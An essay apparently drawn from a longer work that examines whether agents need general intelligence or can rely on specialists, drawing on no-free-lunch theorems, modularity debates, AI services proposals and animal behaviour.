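In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any rule of behaviour a computer can follow, even "do nothing", some reference machine assigns it almost the highest possible score. Such a machine puts a very large weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. They also considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer can run. AIXI gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine but can score close to zero on a different one. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

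They called these reference machines unnatural, and someone could reasonably refuse to use them. But it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. One attempt to identify natural machines mathematically failed. Another suggestion is to accept only machines that can easily imitate some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard.

Critics have also objected to the preference for simplicity itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the environments with 100 bits or fewer. An agent could therefore score highly and still fail in nearly every environment.

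Leike and Hutter's method of proof also shows why no agent can do everything, even with unlimited time and memory. Suppose there are two identical-looking rooms. In one, the left-hand door leads to a lifetime of rewards and the right-hand door leads to nothing, and in the other the doors are swapped. An agent that has to choose a door before learning which room it is in cannot be sure of succeeding in both. A sensible requirement of breadth therefore has to leave some environments out.

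### No free lunch

LeCun also bases an argument against complete generality on the "no free lunch" theorems. David Wolpert proved the first ones in the 1990s for methods of learning from examples, and he and William Macready then extended them to methods of searching for the best option. Wolpert (2020) summarises the theorems in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* as showing that all methods perform equally well if every possible problem is equally likely. LeCun takes this to mean that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently.

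*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the idea with bowls of oatmeal, and two bowls are enough to show it. Someone eats oatmeal on two mornings and predicts each time whether it will be tasty. The two bowls can turn out in four ways. Three methods of prediction all predict "tasty" on the first morning. On the second, one predicts "tasty" again, another predicts that the bowl will be like the first, and the third predicts the opposite of the first.

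| What happens | Correct guesses: always "tasty" | Correct guesses: same as yesterday | Correct guesses: opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasty, tasty | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tasty, nasty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Nasty, tasty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nasty, nasty | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every method gets half its guesses right on average, no better than tossing a coin. The same is true of all 128 possible methods for three mornings. Each is completely right in one of the eight possible histories, completely wrong in another, and half right on average over the other six. Similarly, the theorems about searching show that, averaged over all possible landscapes, a method that looks for the lowest point by walking downhill does no better than one that walks uphill.

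These theorems can't show that specialising is better, because they assume that every problem is equally likely, and on that assumption specialists and generalists have the same average performance. Always guessing "tasty" is a specialised method that works perfectly if the oatmeal is always good, but its average is no higher than any other method's. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) likewise notes that a general-purpose program for sorting things into classes has the same average as any other. On the same assumption, a program designed to predict the shapes of proteins would do no better than guesswork.

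The assumption that all histories are equally likely does not fit the world. If it were true, a thousand tasty breakfasts in a row would give no reason to expect another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that this amounts to assuming learning is impossible. In a real kitchen, the same cook uses the same recipe, so yesterday's breakfast is a good guide to today's.

In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that all search methods tie on a finite set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling the scores within any problem always produces another problem in the set. For example, shuffling the heights on a map of land would produce a landscape with cliffs almost everywhere. A set of realistic maps does not include such landscapes, so a method that follows slopes can have an advantage. Igel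 and Toussaint report that the kinds of problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

Wolpert agrees that the theorems don't require believing that all problems are equally likely, and he uses that assumption to compare methods. But he warns that the world's regularity doesn't by itself show which method to use. If good and bad breakfasts strictly alternated, the world would be perfectly regular, and the best policy would be to expect the opposite of yesterday. A method succeeds when it fits the problems it is used on, so a narrow method is better if the problems are all of one kind, and a broad method is better if they are of many kinds.

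Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard learning methods take as input both data and a set of assumptions about the problem, called a *model*. The same method can therefore work on very different problems if somebody supplies a suitable model for each. This generality is useful in a tool, but less useful to the caretaker at the weather station, who has nobody to choose her assumptions for her.

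LeCun's conclusion is still correct in one respect. Any method of making predictions for 1,000 mornings will get at least 600 right in only about one in seven billion of the possible histories. In that sense, every agent can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. But this is as true of Deep Blue as of a human being, so it isn't a reason to call humans narrow. Nearly all of the histories have no useful pattern, and being unable to predict them, like being unable to predict coin tosses, doesn't stop an agent from being general.

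### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues published a fuller case for specialisation in February 2026. They argue that a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) should set a feasible goal, be consistent and let people measure progress. In their view, every existing definition fails at least one of these tests. Achieving goals in every computable environment is not feasible. Matching human abilities is feasible, but they consider it inconsistent to call such a system general, because humans are not general themselves. OpenAI's definition, which refers to "most economically valuable work", is hard to assess because the list of tasks to test keeps growing.

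A range can be wide without being complete, and the charge of inconsistency again depends on equating the two. A general store is general because it sells many kinds of goods, even though it doesn't sell everything.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the human range isn't really wide. They say that people adapt extremely well, but only within the range of tasks that humans evolved to address. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is not good at chess by an objective standard, because it is fairly easy to write a program that plays much better. This shows how much people's capability varies between tasks. But people have learned to play chess, fly aeroplanes and prove theorems, although nobody evolved to do these things. Either the range that humans evolved to address includes such tasks, and so is very wide, or humans can adapt to tasks outside it.

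Goldfeder and colleagues' argument about resources is stronger. A system that divides limited energy between infinitely many tasks will have almost none for each, so it will lose to a system that concentrates on a few. Training on several tasks at once can also cause *negative transfer*, where learning one task makes the system worse at another. Planning problems quickly become unmanageable in the worst case, and a specialist can avoid many of these cases by limiting the situations it deals with. They also cite trade-offs in biology and competition between firms. Their main example from AI is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein shapes by concentrating on that task.

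An agent doesn't have to divide its energy equally, however. It could put half into the most important task, a quarter into the next, and so on, without ever running out. The resources needed for breadth also depend on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose ten household tasks all require the same 50 units of training, in skills such as recognising objects and planning movements, and each task needs 10 further units of its own.

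| What someone wants | Cost with separately trained specialists | Cost with one generalist |
|---|---|---|
| One of the tasks | 60 | 150 |
| All ten, with 50 units of training in common | 600 | 150 |
| All ten, with nothing in common | 600 | 600 |

The specialist is the better choice for someone who wants only one task done. For someone who wants all ten, the generalist needs a quarter as much training if the tasks share most of it, and has no advantage if they share none. Negative transfer would increase the training the generalist needs. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a similar structure, so they and their opponents could settle much of their disagreement by measuring the overlap between useful tasks. Protein folding and laundry, their favourite example, probably overlap less than most pairs.

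They agree with the computer scientist Richard Sutton that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject, so they do not claim that a specialist needs expert knowledge built into it. They think a protein-folding system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins, even though engineers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a good one.

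### Does adaptability bring generality back?

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence* as the goal of AI research. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. They compare their proposal to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, but object that he calls such a system general and uses humans as the benchmark.

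Speed of learning cannot be enough for Goldfeder and colleagues, because a system could learn board games very quickly and be unable to learn anything else. They seem to recognise this, since their introduction says that adaptability includes the range of tasks a system can learn as well as the time it takes to learn them. Their definition sets that range at everything humans can do and more, which covers plumbing, nursing, law and composing symphonies. They also say that specialising in a wide range of tasks requires the ability to learn "generic knowledge", which they think AI systems could acquire by finding structure in unlabelled data. They also recommend world models, to help systems plan and take on new tasks without further training.

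Goldfeder and colleagues thereby accept a form of generality under another name, since a system that can learn to do any human task has a very broad ability to learn. They nearly say so themselves when they say their own view is closer to the idea that humans are general because they can specialise in any task. Their main objection to that idea is that human adaptation is too limited to be called general.

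They do not concede that a system needs to be competent at many tasks at the same time. A machine could learn plumbing on Monday and forget it on Tuesday while learning to treat wounds, and still be very adaptable. That would suit an employer who chose the tasks and could wait a day for each. But the caretaker had a burst pipe and a bad cut on the same night, and couldn't have postponed either while she learned to deal with the other.

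It also matters who does the adapting. If engineers have to design and train a new specialist for each task, they are the ones adapting, not the system. Deep Blue, for example, could not have built a draughts program, though its makers could have. If the system produces its own specialists, it must be able to recognise what each new task requires and learn it. That ability is general even if each specialist is narrow.

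The proposal is no easier to measure than the definitions it is meant to replace. An evaluator measuring how quickly a system adapts still has to choose tasks for it to learn, and "any task humans can do" covers as many tasks as most economically valuable work does. Tasks that humans can't do count only if they are useful, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "useful". So they also have to decide which tasks matter, as Legg and Hutter had to choose a reference machine.

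### General for what?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines an agent as generally intelligent only relative to a family of tasks, a task distribution, a way to score performance, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. One of his conditions is breadth, which an agent meets if it reaches a chosen score on a large enough share of the tasks drawn from the distribution. For example, it might have to score at least 70 out of 100 on 95 per cent of them.

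Majumdar proves that the same agent can be generally intelligent under one task distribution but not another. He takes a task that the agent does well and a task that it does badly, and considers one setting that contains only the first and another that contains only the second. The proof also reveals a weakness in the condition, because Deep Blue is broad enough to pass if every task is a game of chess. The condition excludes specialists only if somebody has already chosen a varied set of tasks, so it can't determine how varied the set should be.

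Majumdar also argues that generality is fragile. If an agent can't do some task, making that task common enough will cause the agent to fail the condition. He says that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can do this, but that is true only of an agent already close to the limit. Suppose the condition allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks and an agent fails on 1 per cent. The distribution would have to shift at least 4 per cent of its total weight onto tasks the agent can't do before the agent failed the condition.

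Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI are undefined unless they specify a distribution, and that predictions of when it will arrive are "category errors". That goes too far. People call a watch waterproof without saying how deep it can go, and their listeners understand that it should at least survive the rain. Similarly, someone who predicts a machine with general intelligence usually has in mind roughly the tasks that people do. The prediction is vague enough that two people may disagree about whether it has come true, but it isn't meaningless. Majumdar also allows a claim to refer to a limited class of distributions instead of exactly one.

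Generality can depend on the setting without being a matter of taste. Unlike a researcher choosing tasks for a test, the caretaker can't choose what goes wrong over the winter. Suppose a plumber can solve 95 per cent of problems with pipes and 20 per cent of all others, and an all-rounder can solve 80 per cent of problems of every kind. If 90 per cent of the problems at the station involve pipes, the plumber will solve 87.5 per cent of all problems and do better than the all-rounder. If only half involve pipes, the plumber will solve 57.5 per cent and do worse. The two do equally well when 80 per cent involve pipes.

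The station's records might show which kind of winter is more common. If the two kinds are equally likely, the plumber can expect to solve 72.5 per cent of the problems, and the all-rounder 80 per cent. So before the winter starts, the breadth a caretaker needs depends on the range of winters she might face, even if the one she gets brings only pipe problems.

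## Can a collection of specialists replace a general agent?

An employer who can't predict what kind of winter is coming could send a plumber, a nurse and a supply clerk to the weather station instead of one all-rounder. If the team has an expert for every kind of problem, nobody on it needs to be good at more than one thing. This is the strongest objection to the practical claim, because someone who raises it can accept that the world presents many kinds of problems and deny only that any single agent has to be able to handle them all.

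A team of specialists still needs a *router*, which is whatever part of the system decides which specialist gets each problem. The router might be a supervisor, a list of rules, or the specialists' own habit of taking the jobs they recognise. If routing requires a generalist, specialists alone can't replace a general agent.

### Fodor's input problem

Philosophers have argued about routing for decades because some of them think the human mind is a collection of specialists. They call a specialised mental mechanism a *module*. A *domain-specific* mechanism works on one kind of content, such as faces, and a *domain-general* one works on any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought modules handled perception and language but not reasoning or planning. Later writers, many influenced by evolutionary arguments for specialised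 mechanisms, hold that the whole mind is modular, a view called *massive modularity*.

Fodor attacked it in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) with what he called the input problem. Clarke, in *The Mind Almost Works That Way*, sets out the argument, which has five steps:

1. Suppose a mind has only two modules, one for thinking about triangles and one for thinking about squares.
2. Each module is a kind of computer, so it reacts to the form of what reaches it, not to the meaning. The triangle module switches on when it meets a certain mark, and the square module when it meets a different one.
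3. Something must therefore attach the marks before either module switches on.
4. If a single mechanism attaches both marks, it deals with triangles and squares alike. The mind then contains something less specialised than its modules.
5. If each mark has its own mechanism, something must direct triangles to one mechanism and squares to the other. That takes further marks, and the problem in step 3 returns.

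So the mind has either a more general mechanism or an endless series of specialised ones.

Fodor argued that the senses could not end the series. Eyes respond to light and ears to sound, so the body does some sorting before any thinking begins, but most of the things people think about can't be sorted this way. His main example is a module for detecting cheats, which the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed to explain why people reason better about broken bargains than about other rules. Before this module can detect cheating, something has to recognise that people are making a bargain, and no colour or sound is common to a marriage vow, a car sale and a favour between neighbours. Fodor thought that recognising a bargain takes *abduction*, or inference to the best explanation, in which anything a person knows might be relevant. He concluded that the mind has specialists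 for processes such as perception but relies on general reasoning for much of its thinking.

Step 4 proves less than it seems to, because a router that accepts many kinds of input need not be good at many kinds of task. It can specialise in routing, just as a postal worker can sort letters on every subject by reading the addresses, though she couldn't answer most of the letters. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition*, similarly distinguish the information a mechanism can access from what it does with that information. An internet search engine, in their example, has access to the whole internet but does a specialised job.

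The router needs more knowledge when problems are less clearly labelled. Letters have addresses, and counting corners is enough to sort triangles from squares. But the water on the caretaker's floor had no label to show whether it needed a plumber or a roofer. Bargains are more like the wet floor than like letters. *On the input problem for massive modularity* denies that the theory is incoherent but accepts the practical difficulty, calling it "a problem for everyone". A general agent also has to work out what kind of situation it is in before it can use what it knows about plumbing.

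Clarke doubts that routing information to the right specialist takes as much thought as Fodor supposed. A customer at a used-car lot doesn't have to work out that the salesman might cheat her, and a mind that thought through every such detail would soon be overloaded. But Clarke agrees that information has to come together somewhere, and he points out that Cosmides and Tooby never claimed the mind was *entirely* modular. A partly modular theory avoids the input problem by accepting Fodor's conclusion that some part of the mind is more general.

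### Can specialists sort the problems themselves?

Defenders of a fully modular mind can instead reject step 3 and say that nothing has to mark a problem before it reaches the specialists. Barrett made this reply in *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity*, where he compared modules to enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. The molecules in a cell mix in a common pool, and nothing sorts them or delivers each to the right enzyme. Each enzyme has a site that only certain molecules fit. It changes a molecule that fits and releases it into the pool, where another enzyme may work on it. Enzymes can also attach chemical tags that affect what other enzymes do.

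At the station, this would mean replacing the supervisor with a noticeboard. Every expert would read every notice and take the jobs they recognised. Fodor's series would not start, because nobody would have to sort the notices first.

However, the specialists now have to do the sorting, and each must recognise their own problems and ignore everyone else's. Suppose 100 specialists read each notice, and each of the 99 wrong ones has a 1 per cent chance of responding by mistake. The chance that none of them does is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37, so nearly two-thirds of the notices will attract at least one wrong specialist. If the problem is of a new kind, there may be no right specialist, and the notice could go unanswered.

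*Why the Enzyme Model of Modularity Fails to Explain Higher Cognitive Processes* argues that the model avoids the endless series "only at a high cost". It says that modules of this kind could communicate with each other but would still respond only to the form of information, not its meaning. In the wet floor example, a leaking roof and a burst pipe can leave the same puddle, so an expert who reacts only to puddles can't tell which expert is needed.

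When several specialists respond, something has to determine which of them goes ahead. Sperber (2001), in *In Defense of Massive Modularity*, suggests that they compete for limited mental resources. He imagines waking up, seeing that the street is wet and inferring that it has rained. But if today is the first of the month, and someone washes the street on the first of every month, the wet street and the date together remind him of the washing, and he doesn't infer rain. Sperber argues that no higher mechanism has to prompt this memory, which gets resources because it has become more prominent.

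Sperber (2005), in *Modularity and Relevance*, develops this into an account of how the brain might distribute its energy. A frog that sees a fly and a predator at once can rely on a fixed order of priority, with escape first. Humans have too many modules for this to work well, so he thinks energy flows to whichever processes are producing the most new conclusions for the least effort. If two trains of thought are equally productive but one is becoming harder, the other gets the energy. Chemical or electrical activity could indicate which processes are most productive without any part of the brain calculating it. Sperber compares this to a market, which he thinks works better than central planning, but he admits that his account is "vague and speculative".

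Competition among specialists always produces a winner, but it may be the wrong one. In Sperber's account, the brain treats every new conclusion as a gain, whether or not it is true. He expects natural selection to have removed most of the procedures that usually mislead. That is reasonable for problems people have faced for thousands of generations, but much less reassuring for new ones. Sperber notes, for example, that people in cities are startled by harmless loud noises because such noises once deserved immediate attention. Competition also gives no guidance when a problem needs more than one specialist.

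### New problems and shared problems

Barrett and Kurzban reply that specialised modules can often handle problems they did not evolve for, because a module responds to any input with the right form, even one our ancestors never encountered. Driving may use mechanisms that evolved for avoiding collisions, chess may use those for dealing with rivals, and reading may use those for recognising objects. People also recognise faces well, even though every face is new to them at first. They add that the immune system fights germs our ancestors never met, because it combines its parts into an enormous variety of cells, each of which recognises a particular target.

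These examples involve two kinds of novelty. A new face, like a new position in chess, is a problem of a familiar kind. Reading is a new kind of task, so old mechanisms have to work together in a new way, and something has to find the right combination. The immune system searches by making huge numbers of variants and multiplying those that fit, but the caretaker can't try that many ways of stopping a leak. Children learning to read usually have a teacher who already knows how. Barrett and Kurzban concede that people often handle novelty badly.

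Sperber also answers that many of the modules people are born with are learning mechanisms that build further modules. A rat that falls ill after eating something develops an aversion to that food, and each aversion may be a small module. A child's capacity for language produces a separate grammar for each language the child learns. These mechanisms are adaptable only within their own fields, so the rat can't use its food-aversion mechanism to learn a route. A mechanism that could build a module for any field would be a general learner, even if it were called a module.

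Torres Montoya (2018), in *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence*, similarly describes general intelligence as the procedure that discovers and builds narrow solutions. He imagines one system that identifies its environment and looks up the best solution, and another that has no stored solutions and must generate and compare possible ones. The first performs better, but he considers only the second intelligent. His comparison assumes that somebody has already stored a solution for every environment. A stored solution would not be available to the caretaker for a problem that nobody foresaw.

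Some problems need several specialists at once. Suppose a pipe bursts above an electrical panel and a man slips on the wet floor. The plumber wants to reach a valve behind the panel, the electrician wants everyone to keep away from it, and the nurse wants to treat the man where he lies. Each may be right about their own subject, but they can't all have their way. Somebody has to decide what to do first, which takes some understanding of all three subjects.

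Barrett and Kurzban point out that specialised mechanisms can share information. For example, people who hear one speech sound while watching someone's lips form another often report hearing a different sound from the one played. Working memory, which holds information on any subject for a short time, may consist of parts specialised for combining information. Other defenders of modules suggest that language combines the results of different modules in one sentence. But specialists who share information can still conflict, just as the plumber, the electrician and the nurse can hear each other and still disagree about what to do first. Carruthers, in *The Architecture of the Mind*, treats it as a serious challenge to explain how so many modules could produce flexible and creative thought.

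The two sides also disagree about what counts as a specialist. One possible mechanism takes "if the pipe is frozen, it may burst" and "the pipe is frozen", and concludes "it may burst". Barrett and Kurzban call such a mechanism domain-specific even if it reasons about every subject, because it accepts only statements of the right form. They note that Fodor and Sperber would call it domain-general. *On Fodor's Problem* likewise counts a component as a module if it is separable and works largely without information from elsewhere in the mind, even if it deals with many subjects. On definitions like these, a mind made entirely of modules could have some very broad parts, so massive modularity, even if true, wouldn't show that narrow specialists are enough.

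### How good does the router have to be?

A collection of specialists solves a problem only if it has a suitable specialist, the router picks that specialist, and the specialist succeeds. If the chances are independent, the overall success rate is

coverage × routing accuracy × specialist success

Suppose 95 per cent of problems fall within some specialist's field, a router sends 90 per cent of those to the right specialist, and the specialists solve 98 per cent of the problems that suit them. The system then solves 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 84 per cent, of all problems. If the router is right 98 per cent of the time, this rises to about 91 per cent. A general agent that could solve 88 per cent of all problems would outperform the system with the weaker router but not the one with the stronger router.

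The table compares this with other improvements. Its last column is for problems with three separate parts, each of which needs its own specialist.

| System | Success on a problem for one specialist | Success on a problem with three parts |
|---|---|---|
| Original team | 84% | 59% |
| Specialists who never fail | 86% | 63% |
| A specialist for every kind of problem | 88% | 69% |
| Specialists who return most misrouted problems | 90% | 74% |
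| Router that is right 98% of the time | 91% | 76% |

Better routing helps most here because the router was the least reliable part of the original team. Making the experts perfect at their own jobs adds less than two percentage points. The figures for three-part problems are optimistic because they leave out mistakes in dividing the problem and conflicts between the experts' solutions.

The fourth row shows the value of specialists that can recognise problems outside their expertise. In the other rows, a problem sent to the wrong expert goes unsolved. Here, the wrong expert detects the mistake 80 per cent of the time and returns the problem to the router, whose second choice is right 90 per cent of the time. This helps almost as much as the better router. The brittle expert systems McCarthy described would have worked poorly in this arrangement because they usually didn't recognise their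 own limits.

A router can't help with a problem that none of the specialists can handle. If new kinds of problem become common enough to reduce the share the specialists can handle from 95 to 80 per cent, the team with the better router succeeds only about 77 per cent of the time.

A good router, which assigns each task to the right specialist, doesn't need to know as much as the specialists do. The nurse who assesses new patients in an emergency department may know less about hearts than the cardiologist and less about bones than the surgeon, but she has to recognise signs of trouble in both and notice when a pain in the arm comes from the heart. Her job is a single task, but it takes broad knowledge. The team therefore reduces how much breadth any one member needs, but doesn't remove the need for it.

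### Services and patchworks

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a similar arrangement for AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited job for a client, such as translating a document or designing a part. Eventually the services would cover nearly everything people want done, including developing new services. He called this *comprehensive AI services*, which the report's subtitle describes "as General Intelligence". He argued that the services together could provide general capability, so it need not take the form of a single agent with goals of its own.

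The service that develops other services is the most important one for widening the range of problems the collection can handle, because it can build a specialist for a new kind of problem. The collection can therefore adapt even if most of its specialists can't learn anything outside their own jobs. But this doesn't help a client who needs the new service at once, and a client who doesn't know whether to ask for a plumber or a roofer still needs a way to find the right specialist.

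AI researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah took the proposal seriously but doubted that it would remain the best way to build AI. Shah thought developers would probably build integrated agents in the end, because a system trained as a whole can be more efficient than one assembled from separate modules. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), Ngo used the example of a chief executive, who has to combine many kinds of knowledge over several years. A machine can't practice leading a company millions of times, so he expected it to do the job by applying general skills it had learned elsewhere.

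Ngo's example is the stronger objection, because it concerns a job that is hard to divide. A company can hire separate experts in law, finance and engineering, but someone still has to decide whether a legal risk is worth taking for a better product. Shah's point is about which design will outcompete the other, which could depend on the cost of training and the kind of work. Neither argument shows that a collection of services could never handle a wide range of tasks.

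In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues suggest that general capability may first appear in a network of agents that are not general individually. They call this *patchwork AGI*. A network writing a financial report might have one agent find the relevant documents, another extract the figures and a third do the calculations, while a coordinating agent assigns the work. They see a safety risk in this, because people who test each agent separately could miss what the network can do.

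If the hypothesis is right, a system can become general even if none of its builders set out to make a general agent. But the example shows how much may depend on the coordinator, which has to determine what a financial report should contain and whether the pieces fit together. If the coordinator is a broad language model, the network is a general agent assisted by specialists. A fairer test would use a coordinator that could do little except coordinate.

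### Is the team one general agent?

*Extended Intelligence* treats intelligence as a property of an agent together with its context, which offers one way to decide who or what has the team's breadth. In the paper's example, a properly connected battery, wire and socket can light any suitable bulb screwed into the socket, but no one or two of them can do it alone, so the ability belongs to the whole system. Similarly, the plumber, the nurse and the clerk can together deal with a burst pipe, a bad cut and a wrong delivery, though none of them could deal with all three. A team with a router can also meet the paper's minimal definition of an agent, which is a rule for turning situations and rewards into actions, along with whatever carries out the rule.

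The paper also separates the intelligent system from its surroundings, using the example of a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook to find his way around Manhattan. It counts the notebook as part of the system that navigates, but not oxygen, because he also needs oxygen for tennis, mathematics and everything else. By this rule, the team's router would be part of the surroundings because it takes part in every kind of task, even though it lets a group of separate experts handle whatever comes up. The paper makes an exception for the agent itself, but only by assuming at the start which thing is the agent. So the rule can't determine whether the agent is the router, the plumber or the whole team.

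Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, accepts that a general agent might be nothing more than a scheduler that recognises each task and passes it to the best specialist. He considers it irrelevant whether the intelligence is in the scheduler or the specialists, because the system as a whole shows general intelligence.

In practice, it mostly doesn't matter whether an ability belongs to one agent or to a group of specialists. A burst pipe does the same damage whether one mind or five fail to repair it. But where the ability comes from matters if the parts of the system can be separated. *Extended Intelligence* describes George, a hypothetical factory worker in the year 3000 who presses a few buttons and produces far better tools than a master toolmaker of the Stone Age. If the factory breaks down and George can't repair it, he can no longer make tools, while the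 Stone Age toolmaker still can.

Majeed also expects a general agent to succeed in nearly every field with almost no further changes or retraining. A scheduler that needs engineers to build each new specialist doesn't meet that standard, but one that builds its own, as Drexler's services are meant to, might.

### Unnecessary, or built from narrow parts?

The case for specialists can support two conclusions. The first is that generality is unnecessary, even for the system as a whole, as with a plumber whose employer sends her only burst pipes. The second is that a system can be general even if each of its parts is narrow. A successful team at the weather station would support only the second conclusion, because the team would handle many kinds of problems that nobody had chosen for it. According to the practical claim, an ultimate agent must be able to do the same.

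The second conclusion does count against Descartes's view of reason as a universal instrument, because it means broad competence need not come from a single faculty that handles every task.

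## Do living things succeed by generality or by specialisation?

Wild organisms are the clearest examples of ultimate agents, because nobody chooses their problems for them or takes over when they fail. Narrow organisms are common, so not every such agent needs breadth. Koalas eat almost nothing except eucalyptus leaves, and many insects feed on only a few related plants. But rats, crows and people live in many kinds of places and eat a wide variety of food. Comparing such species can help show what breadth is good for and when an organism can do without it.

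### The case for specialised minds

Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, argue that natural selection produces specialised mental mechanisms for the same reason that it produces specialised organs, such as a heart to pump blood and a liver to deal with poisons. When two problems need different solutions, two separate mechanisms can solve them better than a single one, which has to compromise. The anthropologist Donald Symons argued in 1992 that there can be no general problem solver because there is no general problem, only particular ones such as finding food, choosing a mate or escaping from a leopard.

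Vervet monkeys have a different alarm call for each of their main predators. They climb a tree to escape a leopard, look up or dive into the bushes to avoid an eagle, and stand on their hind legs to look for a snake in the grass. If they had only a single call for "danger", listeners wouldn't know which of these to do.

Cosmides and Tooby also make the stronger claim that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have kept our ancestors alive. One of their reasons is that an animal that learns by trial and error has to know what counts as an error, which depends on the kind of problem. Mating with a brother is usually an error, but failing to help him is often one too. An animal that learned not to mate with its relatives and then avoided them in everything else would be worse off.

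Another reason is that some consequences are invisible within one lifetime. By a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, natural selection favours helping a relative when

cost to the helper < relatedness × benefit to the relative

Full siblings have a relatedness of ½. Suppose a woman can give her brother a benefit of 4 at a cost to herself of 3, both measured in reproductive success. Selection favours helping him only if the cost is below 2, half the benefit, so here it favours refusing. But her mother is equally related to both children, so selection favours a mother who urges her to help whenever the cost is below 4, and a brother who urges her to help whenever it is below 8. The woman can't see how her choice affects later generations, and her family has reasons to teach her the wrong rule. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that she could not learn the right rule, and that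 only selection over many generations could have built it in.

Their last reason is that a mind with no built-in guidance has too many possibilities to consider. If an animal can do ten things at each step, it has ten billion possible ten-step plans, and it will starve or be eaten before it has compared them.

These are good arguments against a mind that starts with no goals and no knowledge. They are much weaker against one that combines general reasoning with built-in preferences, and Cosmides and Tooby accept that some mechanisms may be general as long as specialised ones surround them. Their argument is also about how a mind is built, not how much the whole animal can do. They say our ancestors had to solve "an enormously broad array of adaptive problems", including finding food, navigating, raising children and avoiding poisonous plants, which is close to the practical claim. A mind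 made of specialised mechanisms would be one way to meet the demand for breadth, as a team of specialists might be at the weather station.

The number of specialists also depends on how we divide up the problems. *Domains, Brains and Evolution* defines a domain as an adaptive problem or a set of suitably related ones. Escaping from predators could then be one domain for a vervet monkey, or three if escaping from leopards, eagles and snakes are separate problems. A mechanism that served a large enough set of related problems would be fairly general, even though it had a domain.

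### Can evolution prepare an animal for new problems?

If Cosmides and Tooby are right, human competence should be broadest across the problems that hunter-gatherers faced repeatedly. They regard success at new problems as a side effect, because natural selection can't adapt a species to problems it hasn't yet faced. They add that people are generally poor at modern tasks such as playing chess.

Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, reply that our ancestors regularly faced new problems. Pollen records from Europe show that over the past million years the landscape switched repeatedly and irregularly between dense, moist forest and cold, dry steppe. Some swings between glacial and warm conditions took only decades. An animal whose skills all suited the forest would have struggled on the steppe. Chiappe and MacDonald think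 humans responded by evolving general mechanisms, such as working memory and the ability to reason by analogy, which could help with problems that occurred only once.

They agree that a mind with only general mechanisms would have too many possibilities to consider. They propose that evolution supplied the goals and left the methods open. Hunger limits a child to considering actions that might get her food, and she knows she has succeeded when the feeling goes away. But she can get the food by crying for her mother, copying somebody else, stumbling on a new method or making a plan. This also answers part of the argument about errors, because different feelings can indicate success in different areas while the same reasoning serves all of them. It doesn't explain how she could learn Hamilton's rule, which might still require a specialised preference.

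Chiappe and MacDonald's main animal example is the raven. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string, a problem ravens don't meet in the wild. Some birds pulled up a length of string with the beak, held it down with a foot and repeated this until they reached the meat. The separate movements may be innate, but the sequence was new. Heinrich credited the birds with insight because they solved the problem suddenly, without long trial and error. However, each pull brings the meat visibly closer, so a bird might just have repeated what was working.

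Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, objects that selection can only build mechanisms for conditions that recur, so it can't have built one for novelty as such. He thinks general intelligence is an adaptation to abstract relations that hold in many different situations. The string was new to the raven, for example, but the fact that pulling one part of an object moves the rest was not. This fits the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that no method of learning works in a world without regularities. His view also brings the two sides closer together, because a mechanism that works on such relations deals with recurring conditions, as Cosmides and Tooby require, and can solve the kinds of new problems that interest Chiappe and MacDonald.

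### The wasp that repeats herself

The *Sphex* wasp in Newman's account of Descartes has become the standard example of skill without intelligence. She inspected her burrow again each time somebody moved her cricket. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and she never changed her routine. But later writers usually left out that he then tried the same trick on another colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after he had moved it a few times.

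Other observers also got mixed results. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested one wasp on three days, and each time she abandoned the routine after four to seven repetitions. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends found that wasps of a different genus could repeat the routine up to twenty times before abandoning it. Walter Teschner reported in 1959 that a related species never repeated it more than three or four times.

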